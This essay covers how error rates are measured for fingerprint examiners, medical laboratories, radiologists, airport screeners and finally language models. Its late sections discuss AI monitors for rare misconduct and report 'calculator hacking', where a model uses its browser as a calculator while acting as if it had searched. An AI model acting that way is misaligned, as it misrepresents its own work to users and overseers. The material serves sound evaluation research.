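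The commission also asked judges to be cautious about admitting errors from research studies as evidence. Laboratories might refuse to try difficult tests if lawyers could use the mistakes to discredit examiners in routine cases. This concern is reasonable, but if jurors hear about perfect scores on easy tests and not about errors on hard ones, they will overestimate how reliable examiners are. Judges could avoid this by applying the same caution to both kinds of result.

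### What PCAST required

PCAST separated whether a method can work from whether a particular examiner uses it well. It called for black-box studies to answer the first question for methods that rely on human judgement. In these studies, researchers give many examiners many comparisons to which the researchers know the answers, and count the errors without trying to explain how the examiners reach their decisions. The samples must match the quality of evidence in real cases, the examiners must not know the answers, and the organisers must have no stake in the result. PCAST also wanted several studies by separate groups.

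In PCAST's scheme, proficiency tests address the second question. They should cover the full range of samples that an examiner is likely to meet, and an independent party should run them. Ideally, they should also be blind, because people behave differently when they know they are being tested. Declared tests are likely to overestimate accuracy, and PCAST wanted juries to be told this.

The measured error rate also depends on how researchers count errors. PCAST asked them to report the upper limit of the plausible range for the error rate, since a study with no errors in 100 comparisons is still compatible with a rate of 3%. It also asked them to leave inconclusive results out of the denominator. Suppose examiners make 1,000 comparisons, call 990 inconclusive and wrongly declare a match in the other ten. The false-positive rate is 1% of all comparisons but 100% of the conclusive ones, and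 a jury usually hears only conclusive results. The rule stops examiners from lowering their apparent error rate by declining to answer, though a study should still report how often they do so.

Some of the fingerprint studies that PCAST reviewed had too few non-matching pairs. In a 1996 study, 130 experienced examiners in England and Wales compared ten pairs of prints, nine of which presumably came from the same finger. Nobody made a false match on the tenth pair, but a single pair can't show how examiners would do on other non-matching prints. A 2012 study had seven matching pairs and five non-matching ones, and its experts made 17 false matches in 711 conclusive comparisons, or 2.4%. Its purpose was to try out new tools, not to measure accuracy. PCAST found only two studies that were properly designed to measure the accuracy of fingerprint examiners.

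Tests can also make false matches less likely by always including the true source among the candidates, because an examiner can then do well by choosing the closest one. In a 2010 study of bitemarks, some of the marks came from a person whose teeth were not among the three sets of candidates. Board-certified examiners wrongly matched 17% of those marks to one of the three. Bitemark analysis is a much weaker method than fingerprint comparison, so this figure doesn't apply to fingerprints, but a fingerprint test that always included the true source would also hide false matches.

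The measured false-positive rate also depends on which non-matching prints the test uses. A database search returns the prints most similar to the latent one, so if the true source is missing, the examiner sees only non-matching prints that closely resemble it. A false-positive rate from randomly chosen pairs would understate the risk in such searches. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, an FBI examiner was "100 percent certain" that a print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a man in Oregon. The match was wrong, and reviewers blamed it partly on examiners who started from Mayfield's print and then found features in the latent print that weren't there.

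Without suitable tests, experts had made extraordinary claims about their accuracy. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit told a court that the bureau made one error in every 11 million cases. That figure counted only the one mistake the bureau knew of and assumed that any others would have come to light. The FBI Laboratory's own later studies point to an error rate of roughly one in several hundred.

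### Objections from the FBI and the laboratories

In its September 2016 comments, the FBI agreed that forensic science needed high standards and more research funding, but rejected many of PCAST's scientific claims. It argued that PCAST had invented its own criteria for validity without showing that other scientists accepted them, and had overlooked published studies that seemed to meet those criteria. It also complained that PCAST had not said how many black-box studies were enough. The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories' *Response to the report Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) also objected that PCAST's report portrayed commonly used methods unfavourably.

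The complaint about the number of studies is partly justified. PCAST asked for multiple studies by separate groups, but "multiple" is imprecise, and PCAST based its conclusions about fingerprints on two. But that doesn't mean laboratories can do without such studies.

The FBI also pointed to a 2009 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which recommended blind proficiency tests as a more precise check on a worker's accuracy, not as a way to determine error rates. PCAST's position is closer to this than the FBI's comments suggest, because it also states that proficiency tests are not for estimating a method's inherent error rate, which it leaves to black-box studies. The two sides disagree mainly about whether measuring how often an examiner is right is the only way to establish that the examiner can apply a method reliably. PCAST (2017) published an addendum the following January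 addressing the responses it had received.

### Koehler's case for a general error rate

A proficiency test could also estimate error rates if its makers designed it to do so. *Proficiency Tests to Estimate Error Rates in the Forensic Sciences* (Koehler, 2011) describes such a design. Organisers with no ties to the laboratories would draw a random sample of past cases and make new evidence that resembles it, so that easy and difficult cases appear in their natural proportions. They would rate the difficulty of each new item to check the resemblance. They would then choose examiners at random from everyone who testifies in court, allow no refusals, and disguise the test as casework. Random selection matters because, as PCAST also notes, better examiners are more likely to volunteer.

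The error rate would be an average for the whole profession, which may seem unfair to a careful examiner. Koehler compares using it to predicting whether a baseball player will get a hit. Professionals average about one hit in four tries, and a forecaster starts from that figure and adjusts it for the player, the pitcher and the wind. Jurors could similarly start from the general error rate and adjust it for what they learn about the examiner and the evidence.

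Measuring each examiner's error rate is rarely practical, because errors are infrequent. Suppose an examiner makes one false match in 500 comparisons of non-matching prints. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take about 1,500 such comparisons without an error, or 125 years at 12 comparisons a year.

Examiners in the FBI's black-box study received different sets of prints, some harder than others, so their raw error rates aren't directly comparable, according to the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE), a US research centre. Its researchers have used item response theory to estimate the examiners' proficiency and the prints' difficulty together, which can adjust for the differences between sets. But the method can't show how an examiner would do on a kind of print that the test leaves out.

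Koehler rejects the objection that blind testing is impossible or too expensive. He points to its use in military drug testing and to a blind trial of DNA analysis across 129 laboratories in 28 European countries. But these examples show only that blind tests are feasible, and he leaves open who would pay for a national programme and how examiners would find the time.

### Houston's disguised cases

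The Houston Forensic Science Center, which operates independently of the police, began blind testing in 2015 and extended it to fingerprint comparison in November 2017. Its quality division makes up cases and submits them as ordinary requests for analysis. These blind tests supplement the declared ones that accreditation requires.

Disguising a test as a real case is easier in Houston because examiners there receive only the information they need. The National Commission explains that in such a laboratory, a case manager passes on the specimens and relevant facts, and can add a test case without the examiner knowing. In laboratories where examiners talk to detectives and read police reports, the police would have to help invent a convincing case and might have to give false answers to questions. This is expensive, and some people may object to police officers creating simulated evidence.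 Laboratories must also ensure that invented prints don't remain in a criminal database as if they came from a crime scene.

*Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) reports results for 144 of the first 290 blind fingerprint cases. The 144 cases contained 376 latent prints and were submitted over about two and a half years. Most had one print, but some had as many as 13. The database contained the true source of 302 of the prints. The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages.

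| Result | Source in the database | Source not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the right person | 124 | – |
| Linked to the wrong person | 0 | 0 |
| No match found | 154 | 68 |
| Other, such as no search | 24 | 6 |
| Total | 302 | 74 |

Examiners reached the correct conclusion on only 51% of the prints, far below the scores on commercial tests, but they made few of the mistakes themselves. According to CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021), the database's top ten results included the true source for only 126 of the 302 prints (41.7%). Examiners missed the source in only two of those cases, so they recognised the right person 98% of the time when the computer listed that person, while the whole process found the right person 41% of the time.

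A test that supplies the candidate prints can measure only the 98% figure. The blind test also measured the database search, which listed the source less often than the roughly 53.4% expected from the quality of the prints. Police need the figure for the whole process to know how often a print will lead to a suspect, while a court weighing a reported match needs the rate of false matches.

The blind tests found no false matches, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that false matches are very rare. Examiners reported no match on about 220 prints whose true source was missing from the database or from the computer's list, where they could have accepted a wrong candidate. No errors in 220 attempts is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.4%, and that limit could be higher if prints from the same case are not fully independent.

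The blind cases also had a different mix of prints from ordinary work. Examiners judged 92% of the test prints good enough for a database search. In the laboratory's 2018 casework, they judged only 44.8% of 20,494 prints good enough, and more than half had no value for comparison. The gap is partly due to the study leaving out images that nobody had labelled as latent prints. It may affect the error rate less than its size suggests, since examiners set the worthless prints aside before comparing them. But clear prints were more than twice as likely as the poorest ones to lead to a correct conclusion, so the 51% would change with a different mix.

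Unusually clean prints could also make examiners suspect a test. A case is no longer blind once an examiner recognises it as a test, so laboratories need to record such cases and analyse them separately. In a CSAFE summary of the study, Gardner suggests using software that measures print quality to make blind cases more like routine work.

Blind tests are expensive mainly because of the preparation. The National Commission concluded that many laboratories lack the resources to make suitable sets of prints. It suggested that laboratories share digital images and that a government agency such as NIST produce test sets for all of them. Houston's laboratory has enough staff to run a separate quality division, but Criminal Legal News reports that most of the more than 400 US crime laboratories that receive federal money have fewer than two dozen employees. In a laboratory that small, the person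 who prepares the blind case may work beside the examiner who receives it.

### Standards and slow adoption

The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Proficiency Testing* (September 2016) recommended that the Justice Department's laboratories seek tests with rigorous samples that represent the challenges of casework. It also called for suppliers to share their combined results with researchers. PCAST asked more of the FBI's laboratory, calling on it to run more black-box studies and make blind tests a routine part of its casework (*PCAST recommends more forensic science*, 2016). PCAST thought it was not yet realistic to require blind testing everywhere, because laboratories still had to design and evaluate the procedures. It expected blind tests to be in wide use within five years, at least in large laboratories.

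*Standard for Proficiency Testing in Friction Ridge Examination* (2022) is a proposed standard for fingerprint tests from OSAC, a group of committees that develops forensic standards under NIST. It would have all staff take part in at least one testing programme a year. Test makers would have to document how closely their samples match casework in type, quality and condition. They could assess this with anything from an expert's opinion to automated software, though OSAC prefers more objective methods. Tests would also include comparisons with prints chosen arbitrarily and with prints chosen for their similarity, as in a database search. The similar prints would show how examiners deal with hard negatives.

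OSAC also distinguishes the true source of a print from the answer an examiner should give. Two prints may come from the same finger, but if one is badly smudged, the right answer can be "inconclusive". A test that included such prints would reward examiners for recognising when the evidence is too poor to support a conclusion, which a test of clear prints can't do.

The proposed standard calls blind testing "more robust" but also allows declared tests. It warns that a laboratory's compliance doesn't show that its examiners are reliable, because the evidence for that depends on how demanding the test was. Laboratories could therefore keep using easy, declared tests to some extent, but outsiders would have the documentation to judge how much a pass shows about the examiners.

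Blind testing has spread more slowly than PCAST hoped. CSAFE, whose web page on fingerprint research lists work up to 2023, says adoption has been slow because the culture of forensic laboratories has not encouraged blind tests and because a disguised fingerprint or firearms case is much harder to prepare than a disguised drug sample.

Opposition from examiners doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to blind testing. Gardner and Neuman (2023), in *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, surveyed 338 working examiners and found that most had no strong views on it. Those whose laboratories already used blind tests viewed them significantly more favourably than the others. Experience with the tests may have improved their opinion, or laboratories with more receptive staff may have adopted the tests first.

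## How medicine and airport security test for rare cases

Most samples in a hospital laboratory are ordinary, most women who attend breast screening are healthy, and an airport screener may never see a real bomb. Medical laboratories check their staff with announced samples, radiology researchers include many cases of disease in test sets, and airports insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. Experiments with radiologists and airport screeners have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, so a tester can't correct a human examiner's score just by reweighting it to match how often targets appear in real work.

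### Announced samples for medical laboratories

US laboratories that run anything beyond the simplest medical tests must enrol in a proficiency testing programme. US federal regulations (eCFR) require them to treat the programme's samples like patients' specimens, testing them alongside the day's other work with the usual staff, methods and number of repeats. A laboratory that deliberately sends a test sample elsewhere for analysis may lose its certificate for at least a year.

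Sources disagree about whether these tests are blind. The National Commission on Forensic Science, in its 2016 draft, cited medical laboratories as a model because the law required "routine blind proficiency testing" of them. Under the regulation, however, programmes must tell laboratories when samples will ship. The person who runs the test also signs a statement that the sample was treated like a patient's, which requires knowing which sample was the test. The laboratory therefore knows it is being tested, though it doesn't know the right answer, and *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025) classes such tests as declared.

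The rules for Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer, allow something closer to a surprise test. Everyone who examines the slides takes a test at least once a year, and the testing visit may be unannounced. But examinees get a set of ten slides and two hours to finish, so they know they are being tested once it begins.

eCFR also fixes part of the item mix by requiring at least one slide from each of four categories: unusable, normal, low-grade abnormality, and high-grade abnormality or cancer. At least two slides in ten are therefore abnormal, and an examinee who knows the rule knows that the set includes a serious case. For the technicians who screen slides first, a correct answer earns ten points, calling a normal slide abnormal earns five, and calling a high-grade slide normal loses five. The pass mark is 90%. On an otherwise perfect test, a technician who calls one high-grade slide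 normal fails with 85%, while one who calls two of seven normal slides abnormal passes with 90%. The scoring reflects how much worse it is to miss a cancer, but a pass gives little information about how many healthy women a technician would send for further tests.

Other programmes leave out some of the hardest samples. In haematology, a cell identification counts as correct if at least 80% of a panel of referee laboratories, or of all participants, agree on it. If neither group agrees, the programme may leave the sample ungraded. This protects laboratories from unfair marking, but it also removes cases that divide competent people. *Comparisons of real versus synthetic proficiency testing items* (MacKenzie and Marrington, 2024) reports that some regulatory programmes, which need most participants to pass, similarly avoid difficult samples or label them "educational" and exclude them from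 the assessment. MacKenzie and Marrington, who work for a British programme, object that these are often the samples on which a wrong answer would do a patient the most harm.

### How closely a sample must resemble a patient's

Under the US regulation, samples should "mimic actual patient specimens when possible". The international standard for organisations that run proficiency tests is weaker. Its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2023) says that test items "usually match" what laboratories routinely handle, but only in a note, and notes in these standards are not binding. Matching was a requirement in the previous edition, as Middlebrook (2023) notes in *ISO/IEC 17043:2023*, a summary of the changes. According to MacKenzie and Marrington, a separate standard puts some of the duty on buyers by requiring medical laboratories to choose programmes whose samples mimic patients' samples as far as possible.

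The wording is loose for practical reasons. Very high and very low concentrations usually matter most to doctors, but programmes can't ethically take a large volume of blood from someone who is anaemic, so they often dilute ordinary blood products or add the substance to be measured. A programme can therefore use either natural samples with mostly ordinary values or partly artificial samples that cover the full range.

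Artificial samples can change the results. A programme that MacKenzie and Marrington describe sent out three kinds of serum containing the hormone progesterone: natural serum, serum with added hormone, and serum from pregnant women. The gap between the readings from one manufacturer's instruments and the others' depended on the kind of serum, perhaps because pregnant women have more of a protein that binds the hormone. In another programme, laboratories using different methods to measure a type of cholesterol disagreed much more on frozen, pooled serum than on fresh serum from single donors. Results from the frozen samples alone would have overstated how much those methods disagree on real patients.

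Laboratory scientists call a sample commutable if different methods give the same pattern of results on it as on patients' samples. They can test this by running the sample and patients' samples through the same instruments.

### When laboratories don't know it is a test

A laboratory that knows which sample is a test can take more care with it. *A novel proficiency test* describes laboratories that measure a test sample several times and report the average, although they measure routine samples once. If a method's random error has a standard deviation of 10% and the programme accepts results within 15% of the true value, a single measurement fails about 13% of the time. The average of four measurements fails only 0.3% of the time. The paper also reports anecdotes of laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate their instruments when test samples arrive.

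In a comparison from the 1970s, most laboratories did acceptably on samples mailed to them as tests, but many did poorly on identical samples disguised as patient samples. The US Center for Disease Control considered this kind of blind testing impractical on a national scale and proposed supervised checks at the laboratories instead.

Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, examined 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 methadone clinics. The clinics submitted prepared samples as if they came from patients. The laboratories' error rates ranged from 11% to 94% on samples containing barbiturates and from 0% to 100% on samples containing cocaine. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests. These results predate the current US rules and modern instruments, so the error rates don't describe laboratories today,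 but laboratories still have the same reason to take extra care with known tests.

Disguised samples later became routine in drug testing. Under the US government's 2017 guidelines for testing federal employees, agencies should mix these blind samples in with the real ones at a rate of at least 3%, up to a yearly maximum. About 75% of the blind samples should be drug-free, which is enough to reveal false alarms. Another 15% should contain drugs, and 10% should imitate attempts to cheat.

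Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards (2020), in *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*, note that most forensic laboratories rely entirely on declared tests, whereas medical and drug testing also use blind ones. The contrast holds better for drug testing than for medical laboratories, whose compulsory US programmes also use declared tests. Mejia and colleagues list several advantages of blind tests: the samples have to resemble real cases, the tests cover the whole process from receipt to report, and examiners have no reason to change their behaviour. Some forensic laboratories already use blind tests, including Houston's, whose programme Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*.

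### Test sets full of disease

Breast screening finds roughly five cancers in every 1,000 women, so a random sample would need about 20,000 examinations to include 100 cancers. Researchers therefore enrich the test set by collecting enough cancer cases and adding perhaps one to three times as many healthy ones. Several radiologists usually read the same set in these reader studies, and the researchers compare their answers with the known diagnoses.

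Enrichment makes the measured precision misleading, but researchers can correct it with the formula for precision if the error rates stay the same. The error rates may change, though, because the diseased patients in a study often differ from those a doctor would meet. If researchers compare patients with advanced cancer from a specialist hospital with young, healthy volunteers, both groups are too easy to classify. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) described this problem in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, and doctors now call it spectrum bias.

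*Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* (Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues, 1992) showed that the measured accuracy of a paper strip for detecting urinary infections depended on the mix of patients tested. Before seeing the results, doctors judged how likely each of 366 patients was to have an infection. Among patients they thought more likely than not to be infected, the strip had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 42%. Among the others, its sensitivity was 56% and its specificity 78%. The first group had more obvious symptoms, so a study in a clinic for people with severe symptoms would have made the strip look far better at catching infections than it is in a routine check.

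### The same mammograms at two base rates

Spectrum bias can affect any detector, including a chemical one. Human readers may also judge the same image differently when disease is rare.

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the later session.

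The images were the same, so spectrum bias can't explain the difference. But the radiologists also knew the second session was a study and may have taken more care. The experiment changed both the base rate and the radiologists' awareness of being tested, so it can't show how much each contributed. With 50 cancers, the 30% figure is also uncertain by more than ten points either way.

People can perform worse when they know they are being tested. In *The "Laboratory" Effect* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues had nine radiologists reread mammograms under study conditions, and on average the radiologists had done better in the clinic. Perhaps they concentrated less when no patient's health depended on the answer.

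An earlier experiment, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Rockette and colleagues, 2003), seems to contradict Evans and colleagues more directly. Gur and colleagues varied the share of chest X-rays with a given abnormality from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on the area under the ROC curve. But that area measures only how well readers rank the images, so it would not show whether readers became less willing to report abnormalities when these were rarer.

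### Why rarity raises the threshold

A reader who demands stronger evidence when disease is rare is behaving sensibly in one respect. Suppose each image gives the reader an impression of how suspicious it looks. Impressions of healthy images follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and impressions of diseased images follow the same curve around an average of *d*. If π is the base rate, the reader makes the fewest errors in total by saying "yes" above the threshold

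t = d/2 + ln((1 − π)/π)/d

The table shows the result for *d* = 2.

| Base rate | Best threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reader's eyesight and skill are the same in every row. At a base rate of 1%, avoiding false alarms on the many healthy images reduces total errors more than catching the few diseased ones. Radiologists evidently don't aim only to minimize total errors, or they would miss nearly every cancer.

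The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is wrong for cancers and bombs. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the best threshold at a base rate of 1% would be 1.0 again. Raising the threshold as targets become rarer is therefore harmful when the reader responds to how seldom "yes" is correct and neglects how bad a miss would be.

This model also gives a rough estimate of how the false-positive rate might have changed in the mammography experiment. An increase in detection from 70% to 88% of cancers corresponds to lowering the threshold by about 0.65 standard deviations. If the radiologists' false-positive rate had been 10% in ordinary work, the same shift would have raised it to about 26%. An enriched test can thus overstate both how many cancers readers catch and how many healthy women they recall.

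### Mammography software in test sets and in screening

Software with a fixed threshold doesn't become less likely to flag a given examination when cancers are rare, but test sets enriched with cancers can still give the wrong impression of it. *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019) compared an AI system with 101 radiologists on 2,652 examinations, 653 (25%) of which showed cancer. The area under the ROC curve was 0.840 for the system and 0.814 for the radiologists. This is good evidence that the system could rank those examinations about as well as the radiologists did in the study. It doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done in their ordinary work, or how they would use the system's advice.

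*Use of Artificial Intelligence for Image Analysis in Breast Cancer Screening Programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the early evidence and found that results differed greatly between two kinds of study. In five small studies, radiologists read test sets under laboratory conditions. Of the 1,086 women in these studies, 520 had cancer, and all five AI systems were more accurate than a single radiologist. Three larger studies, with 79,910 women, compared AI systems with the decisions radiologists had made in practice, and 34 of the 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. The two groups of studies tested different systems, so the setting may not explain the whole reversal. The larger studies may also have favoured the radiologists, because a cancer that a radiologist noticed was more likely to be diagnosed.

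A randomised trial at the natural base rate avoids most of these problems. In the Swedish MASAI trial, two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, software scored each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. Only one radiologist usually read it, unless the risk was high. *The Lancet* published the main results in 2026. The table includes interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a woman's negative screening and her next screening.

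| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

More than 100,000 women took part, but the two groups together had only 175 interval cancers, and the difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that using AI was not worse, and it did. The higher sensitivity may also overstate the benefit, because screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, and these count as successes.

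At the trial's base rate of about 0.8%, the sensitivity and specificity with AI imply that around 30% of the women recalled had cancer. In a test set with 25% cancers, the same two rates would give 95%. The trial also measured how radiologists use the software's scores, which no reader study of software alone could measure. The scores may change the prevalence effect, since a radiologist reading the high-risk mammograms sees cancer more often than usual.

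### Visual search and airport luggage

Much of the evidence on rare targets comes from psychologists interested in airport screening. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images of assorted objects. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

At the lowest base rate, 10,000 pictures would contain 100 tools, and volunteers would miss about 30 of them. A tester relying on results from the balanced set would expect only 7 misses, so a precision calculated from those results would also be wrong.

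In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a less worrying explanation for why people miss rare targets. People who press "no" hundreds of times in a row may press it again before they can stop themselves. When volunteers could correct their last answer, the extra misses largely disappeared. In *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also allowed corrections but used images resembling luggage X-rays, and many misses remained. Hasty keypresses probably explain much of the effect in easy searches but less in difficult ones.

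*Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria in Visual Search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) later separated two effects of rare targets. People need more evidence before they call a suspicious object a target, which fits the threshold model above. They also give up searching sooner, so they may never look at the object.

Trained staff also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new US screeners on simulated bags. The screeners worked through three blocks in which at most 5% of bags contained a threat, then a block in which 50% did and they received immediate feedback, then another block with few threats. They detected more threats in the 50% block. They also did better in the last block than in the first three, so a short period of frequent threats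 may make screeners more willing to report a threat for a while. Practice could account for part of that improvement, because the blocks always ran in the same order.

### Fictional threats and covert tests

Airports can show screeners threats more often without putting anyone in danger. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, a message explains that the threat was fictional. If not, a message reports the miss. The screener knows that such images will appear but not when.

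Inserting fictional threats into images of bags resembles a blind test, but it also changes the work it measures. If one bag in a hundred contains a fictional threat, screeners work at a base rate of at least 1%, although real bombs are extremely rare. If rarity raises screeners' threshold for flagging a bag, the fictional threats should lower it. The measured detection rate then applies to real threats only while the programme continues, and only if real threats resemble the pictures in the software's library. Screeners may also learn to recognise those pictures or flaws in how the software inserts them.

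Airports also need each screener's false-alarm rate. They can estimate it from how many bags without a fictional threat the screener sends for a search, because hardly any of those bags contain a real threat.

Results for individual screeners accumulate slowly. An airport needs to show each screener around 250 fictional threats to estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within five percentage points. If one bag in a hundred contains a fictional threat, each screener has to check 25,000 bags. A reliable rate for each kind of weapon would take several times as many.

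Covert tests go further by sending an undercover tester through the checkpoint with a hidden mock weapon. Such a test covers the body scanner, the pat-down and the X-ray, and it need not look artificial to the staff. In June 2015, ABC News reported that US government testers had got banned items past security in 67 of 70 attempts. Seventy attempts are enough to show a serious weakness, since the failure rate was probably above 85% even allowing for chance. But the exercise was closer to a stress test than a measure of how often an ordinary smuggler would succeed, because the testers worked for the government and could choose methods that exploited known weaknesses.

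### Language models as examiners

Developers now use language models to judge answers and to monitor other models for misconduct, which is usually rare. If a model judges each case in a fresh session with the same instructions, earlier cases can't change its threshold, because it has no record of its previous answers. This is an advantage over human examiners, and it makes reweighting safer.

The advantage may disappear if the model sees many cases in one session. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few worked examples before each question and found that it tended to give the answer that was most common among the examples. GPT-3 is an old model and the examples were part of its instructions, so this is only indirect evidence about a current model monitoring a long stream of harmless cases. Telling a monitor that attacks are rare could have a similar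 effect.

A developer can adapt the mammography experiment to check whether the frequency of attacks affects a particular monitor. The developer places the same attacks in two streams, one where half the cases are attacks and one where 1% are, keeps the instructions identical, and compares the share of attacks flagged in each. The radiologists learned that they were in a study, but software can repeat the test hundreds of times without learning this, provided that the cases look real. If the shares differ, the developer should either measure the monitor at the base rate it will encounter in use or start a fresh session for every case.

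## How to estimate real failure rates, including rare ones

Once a system is in use, its operator can estimate how often it fails by grading a random sample of its work. Before release there is no such work to sample, so the developer must predict the failure rate from other evidence. In both cases, the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any sample small enough to grade.

### Forecasts from replayed conversations

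OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, assumes that users will ask a new model much the same things as they asked the last one. Models rarely recognise these replays as tests, and Williams and colleagues also checked how well the replays predict misbehaviour. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
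2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the marking instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have a language model, the grader, count the replies that show it. The share of such replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

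The researchers applied this to launches in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, the latest of these models. For example, the grader found harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 real replies and banned self-harm content in about 4.

They first asked whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. For comparison, they used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a stress test of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six errors were in the extremism category, where no model failed on any prompt,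 so the stress test couldn't show a change in either direction. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

Predicting the size of a rate is harder. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. At a factor of five, if the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the real rate could be anywhere from 2 to 50.

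The simulation also did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging because forecasts are most useful when rates change, but a developer learns only after release which rates have changed.

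The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than the challenging prompts do is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after release but before looking at the real rates. The original forecasts had no clear advantage over the challenging prompts (p = 0.13, meaning that chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large 13% of the time), but the improved ones did (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, OpenAI found and corrected mistakes in its data, which raised the second p-value to 0.047, and it no longer treats that result as confirmation.

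Their largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but most of the largest errors remained. They therefore came mainly from how the simulation ran the model rather than from changes in what users asked. Without that fault, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can fix such a fault, but they had no sign of this one before release.

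OpenAI produced the forecasts, measured the real rates and judged how well they agreed, and its own GPT-5 model graded both sets of replies. If the grader missed half of all deceptive replies, it would halve both the forecast and the measured rate, and the forecast would look just as accurate. Agreement between the two therefore shows only that the simulation predicts what the grader will report. The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and developers who reach the model through their own software, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

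### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether the public WildChat collection could replace them. They had each of three GPT-5 models write the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these replies missed the real failure rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

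Those results are useful given that WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when users were talking to much older models. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which the grader used to spot deceptive or otherwise misaligned actions. Hiding that reasoning raised the average error for those actions from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat users were talking to ChatGPT, so their conversations may predict the behavior of other companies' models less well. The collection also contains little that resembles an agent's work.

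### What a result with no failures can show

A simulation can measure only the failures that occur in it. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Suppose a system's true failure rate is *p* and a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time, set

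(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system passes all *n* trials, the 95% upper bound *p* on its failure rate is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

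The table gives the chance that a system with a given true failure rate passes a test without any failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items.

| True failure rate | 520 items | 2,100 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
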